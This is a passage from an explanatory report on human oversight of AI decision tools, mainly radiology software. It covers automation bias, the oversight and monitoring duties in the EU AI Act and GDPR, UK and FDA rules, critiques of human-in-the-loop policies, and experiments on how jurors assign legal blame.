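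Accountability is harder to settle. Manufacturers' instructions typically make the health professional responsible for every decision, which makes little sense if no professional was involved. Keeping a radiologist only to sign reports would provide someone to blame, but it wouldn't protect patients if the radiologist had no time to look at the images. Responsibility could instead rest with the hospital or the manufacturer, and Nash and colleagues say this needs to be agreed before autonomous reporting begins.

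Removing the person also removes a source of information about errors, because there are no longer two readings to compare. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has cleared. If the radiologists found no errors in 3,000, the hospital could be reasonably confident that the AI was wrong about fewer than one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared. Rereading the sample would also let radiologists and trainees keep seeing normal X-rays, which they need to recognise abnormal ones.

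The case for letting the AI decide alone is stronger for routine chest X-rays than for emergency head scans, where a wrong all-clear can do serious harm within hours. Making that case also requires evidence that the AI alone does at least as well as the person and the AI together, which many trials don't provide.

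## What do laws require of users, deployers and developers, and who answers for errors?

Laws on AI advice mostly rely on a person to check it. The European Union requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and its data protection law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The United States exempts some medical software from regulation because a clinician can review the basis for its advice. These rules protect people only if the person checks the AI well, and the evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that.

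### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its strictest duties on the developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software, including bleed detectors, falls into this group. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking students' work or deciding who gets public benefits.

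The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer can take on a developer's duties, even without writing any software, by changing the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could therefore have to meet the requirements for developers. The chatbot's original developer can't avoid those requirements just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes such uses.

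Four articles matter most for the combined system:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system's operation and suspend it if it becomes dangerous |
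| 72 | Developers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |

Article 14 requires the developer to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or to specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

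Article 26 requires a hospital, as the deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't specify whether "support" includes enough time to look at each scan. The German engineering association VDE lists further duties, including checking that input data suit the system's purpose and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise. An employed radiologist has no separate duties under the Act, because the organisation is the deployer. A doctor who runs a practice alone would be both deployer and user.

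Article 72 requires the developer to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements throughout its life. Effective oversight is one of those requirements, so one could argue that the developer has to find out whether users still catch the system's errors. But the article explicitly mentions interactions with other AI systems, not with users. The developer also depends largely on hospitals for data about overrides and outcomes, which many hospitals don't collect. Neither Article 26 nor Article 72 clearly requires anyone to measure how accurate the person and the AI are together.

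### When these duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

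A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so many existing systems will stay outside them. A bleed detector sold in 2027 and never redesigned, for example, could remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

For medical devices and some other regulated products, the Commission can also limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where the law on that product already protects people at least as well. It must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. This could spare developers duplicate paperwork, but much will depend on what the Commission accepts as equivalent, since requiring software to be accurate does not protect patients in the same way as requiring that users be able to catch its errors.

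The date when Article 72 starts to apply is less clear. The Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act, none of which contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, concludes that developers of AI in regulated products have had to monitor their systems since 2 August 2026. But according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the obligations for high-risk systems are postponed together with the rules that classify systems as high-risk. This seems the more natural reading, since Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems and the article that defines them is not yet in effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

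The Omnibus weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union says it made the change because of the burden on smaller companies. Patients may lose little, since the doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors even after a 20-hour course.

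Technical standards will determine much of what the Act means in practice, because a developer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, has appeared. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Its English edition from the German standards institute, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding practical guide to human oversight.

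### Awareness of a bias is not protection from it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the duty to enable awareness in detail. They believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found almost nothing in its legislative history to explain why it names only this one. Their main objection is that making people aware of automation bias, for example with an on-screen warning, could fail to reduce it, while other measures, such as a lighter workload, could reduce it without raising awareness.

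The duty also falls on the party with less control over automation bias. Research links this bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment, as well as to interface design. The developer controls the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet only Article 14, which covers developers, mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes they control. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

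Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as a matter of giving notice, which they could do by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this approach because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that requirement is meaningless if nobody checks whether a measure worked.

A stronger warning can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and users accept 99% of its right advice and reject 20% of its wrong advice. A warning makes them more suspicious, so they accept 98% of its right advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice. They correct four more of the AI's 20 errors but wrongly reject about ten more of its right answers. Automation bias falls, but the pair makes about six more mistakes overall. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the law gives developers a reason to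 encourage such suspicion, because it mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, while deployers and the people affected by the decisions suffer the consequences.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that one possible explanation for the law's narrow focus is that lawmakers prefer human errors to machine errors. That preference would be easier to defend in a court or a welfare office than in radiology, where a missed bleed harms the patient just as much whether a person or a machine missed it.

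### How would anyone prove a breach?

A developer that breaches Article 14 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it, since the user might have made the same mistake alone. Establishing bias requires evidence from many decisions, and usually an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-enacting a workplace after an accident would cost too much, so courts will probably depend on experts who review the records. An expert could look at what a hospital told its overseers, or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

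People may also disagree about the right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other research, a developer says its hiring software is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the developer's test. But the employer may judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer accepts the software's choices, an expert can't easily say whether bias influenced the overseer, because people disagree about what an unbiased overseer would have done.

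This objection is weaker in medicine, where later scans often settle the matter. And a deployer that already measures how its staff decide would not need to re-enact anything. Seeded errors, for instance, could indicate how many mistakes reviewers catch under normal conditions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also observes that traditional compliance tests don't suit requirements like this one. The problem also arises outside Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

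Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard but expect little willingness to do it. The draft standard that followed a year later goes somewhat further than they expected. The table of contents published by DIN lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and overload. The final version would fix much of what is wrong with the awareness duty if it requires developers to test how real users respond to wrong advice, but very little if a questionnaire is enough, because a user can know all about automation bias and still accept the wrong answer.

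Some systems may be exempt from the duty. A developer can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks that decision before the system goes on sale. But an AI's second opinion can change people's minds even when the developer intends it only as support. Laux and Ruschemeier would let developers use the exception only after considering automation bias.

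### When advice counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice undermined many organisations' assumption that they could avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

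The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, or from SCHUFA, which would not count as having made a decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. An employer could train its recruiters, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to override the software's ranking, but if the recruiters nearly always follow the ranking, it may legally count as the decision. The EU's data protection authorities were more optimistic in a 2021 joint opinion, which said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22 of the GDPR.

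The Court gave no figure for "strongly". For the reasons given earlier, a high agreement rate would be poor evidence of strong reliance by itself. A better measure would be how often the advice changes the decision. In the farm trial, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the analysts' choices. If a lender's staff depended that much on a credit score, it would be hard to argue that the score was only one factor among many.

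The UK has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

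The British test depends on what the person did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score mattered. The two often lead to the same result, but they can differ. A loan officer might spend twenty minutes on every application, read all the documents and then follow the score in 99% of cases. That involvement might well count as meaningful in the UK, but an EU court could still find that the bank drew strongly on the score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

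The new law also allows more automation. Organisations in the UK can generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so these conditions would matter more to a hospital that wanted an AI to report X-rays alone than to a lender.

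### How the United States regulates medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than a patient.
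- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A bleed detector fails the first condition, so the FDA regulates it even though a radiologist reads every scan. A language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis could meet all four. Hospitals therefore use both regulated and unregulated tools. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) describes diagnostic AI in radiology as regulated, but risk scores in emergency departments and generative AI in primary care as often unregulated.

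In January 2026, the FDA loosened its 2022 guidance, which had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense because a list of three treatments is no safer than one if two of the three are wrong, but a single answer gives the doctor less reason to think about alternatives.

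The fourth condition is the most doubtful because a tool can meet it by letting doctors review its reasoning, even if they don't do so. The doctors in Pakistan could inspect everything ChatGPT had written and still missed many of its errors. The FDA considers whether a clinician has time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for urgent decisions will usually remain regulated. But the FDA doesn't ask the developer of an exempt tool to show that users catch its mistakes.

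The FDA handles updates to regulated devices through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. A developer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining a bleed detector on images from a new scanner;
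- a protocol that sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each change, and how users will learn of it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The developer can release an update without another application if it stays within the plan, passes the tests and doesn't change what the device is for. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a developer specified in its original assessment.

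These plans let developers fix a model quickly when scanners or patients change. But a plan that sets a pass mark only for overall accuracy would allow the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified, in which a more accurate update makes new mistakes where users have stopped checking. A developer could close this gap by also checking the update's compatibility score, described earlier, and testing the update with users if the score is low.

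### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made only by an algorithm, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

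Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice and override good advice, both in ways that can add to discrimination. The rules then create a false sense of security and make flawed tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer critics of a questionable algorithm by promising that a human will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame that human, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account for choosing the tool.

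He proposes that institutions, not individual frontline staff, should answer for the use of an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the tool. If research showed that caseworkers could not spot the algorithm's errors, the agency could not rely on them as a safeguard.

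The most useful part of Green's proposal is that the agency would bear the burden of showing that oversight works. At present, critics usually have to show that it has failed, often without access to the data. The agency is in a much better position to provide evidence because it chose the tool and controls the records.

But evidence from before deployment may not remain valid as cases and workloads change, so an agency would have to keep measuring. A strict requirement for proof could also delay useful tools. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support nearly halved radiologists' reading workload with no sign of harm, and a screening programme would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that its own radiologists use the AI less well. A small child welfare agency may not be able to run a convincing study by itself. Human oversight can also sometimes work, as it did when call workers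 in Allegheny County resisted badly wrong scores.

Other writers accept much of Green's diagnosis but want to fix the conditions in which people oversee AI. EDPS defines oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It says that operators need enough time to react and an interface that helps them intervene, and that the system should detect cases it can't handle and pass them on. It adds that people with the formal power to override the system may not do so if they fear the consequences when the system turns out to be right.

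One of its examples is the 2020 school exams in England, which the government cancelled because of the pandemic. The exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm, and the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. Better-trained overseers would have made little difference without the authority to act, but Green's demand for public justification before use might have done more.

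Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a proposal by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They want hospitals to build in the four conditions mentioned earlier (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it. For instance, a hospital could refuse to buy software that doesn't report error rates for patients similar to the hospital's, or calculate before launch how many minutes staff will need for each alert.

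The four conditions give a hospital something to check, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not. But they don't fully answer Green's objection, because the doctors in the heart-sound experiment had the time and authority to reject the AI's answers and still accepted many wrong ones. Meeting all four conditions removes the obvious reasons for oversight to fail, but the hospital still needs to test whether the oversight works.

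### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, even if they barely controlled the system. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

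One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and coolant escaped, but a control-room light suggested the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had misread a situation that the design made very hard to interpret.

A later accident shows that the operator can also be partly at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to identify her correctly, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had given her the kind of monotonous monitoring job that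 Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Clinicians face a version of this problem when they disagree with an AI. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a doctor who judges a thyroid cyst harmless on ultrasound, while an AI flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop has become a way to shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

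### Experiments on blame

Legal blame for following and for overriding is not necessarily equal. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested one side of this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked members of the public to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's error was always the same, but the researchers varied what people read about the AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

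| What participants read | Share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 49% |

Jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly for overriding a correct AI flag than for missing the bleed without any AI. They were only slightly more lenient when the AI also missed the bleed than when no AI was used, and that difference could have been due to chance. A radiologist who expects to face such a jury has a reason to report whatever the software flags, even when they think it is wrong. This would reduce missed bleeds but cause more false alarms and unnecessary tests.

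When people learned that half of the AI's flags for bleeds were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for dismissing one fell from 73% to 49%. Such an error rate is realistic where bleeds are uncommon. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer, where the share fell from 79% to 73%. A hospital that records how often its software's flags are wrong can therefore protect its radiologists as well as its patients, but it shouldn't count on those records to shield radiologists from blame.

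In a 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, the researchers varied how the radiologist had worked. About 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. As the experiments on cognitive forcing showed, reading the scan first may or may not improve accuracy. But it seems to make the radiologist look more careful, and a hospital could be tempted to adopt the practice for that reason alone.

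Neither experiment covers the opposite case, in which a radiologist follows a false flag and treatment harms the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) gives some idea of how people might judge it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. Respondents judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection, so the public doesn't simply punish doctors for listening to an AI.

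These results are better evidence of what doctors might fear than of how courts will rule. All of the participants read short written scenarios, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial.

### Who has to pay

A patient harmed by a wrong decision can usually sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence. Suing the developer has been harder, partly because courts disagreed about whether software is a product and partly because the developer could blame the doctor who was supposed to catch the error.

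A new EU directive on product liability removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it is likely.

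The directive also limits how far a developer can avoid liability by blaming the doctor. If a software defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the developer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced. For example, if a defective bleed detector clears a scan and the radiologist also misses the bleed, the patient could claim full compensation from the developer. The developer might then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Courts would still have to decide when a missed bleed counts as a defect, since even good software misses some.

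This protection covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan, an unfair grade or a wrongly rejected job application. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including discrimination claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People harmed by such decisions have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on negligence, under which they may have to prove that a person or organisation did something wrong.
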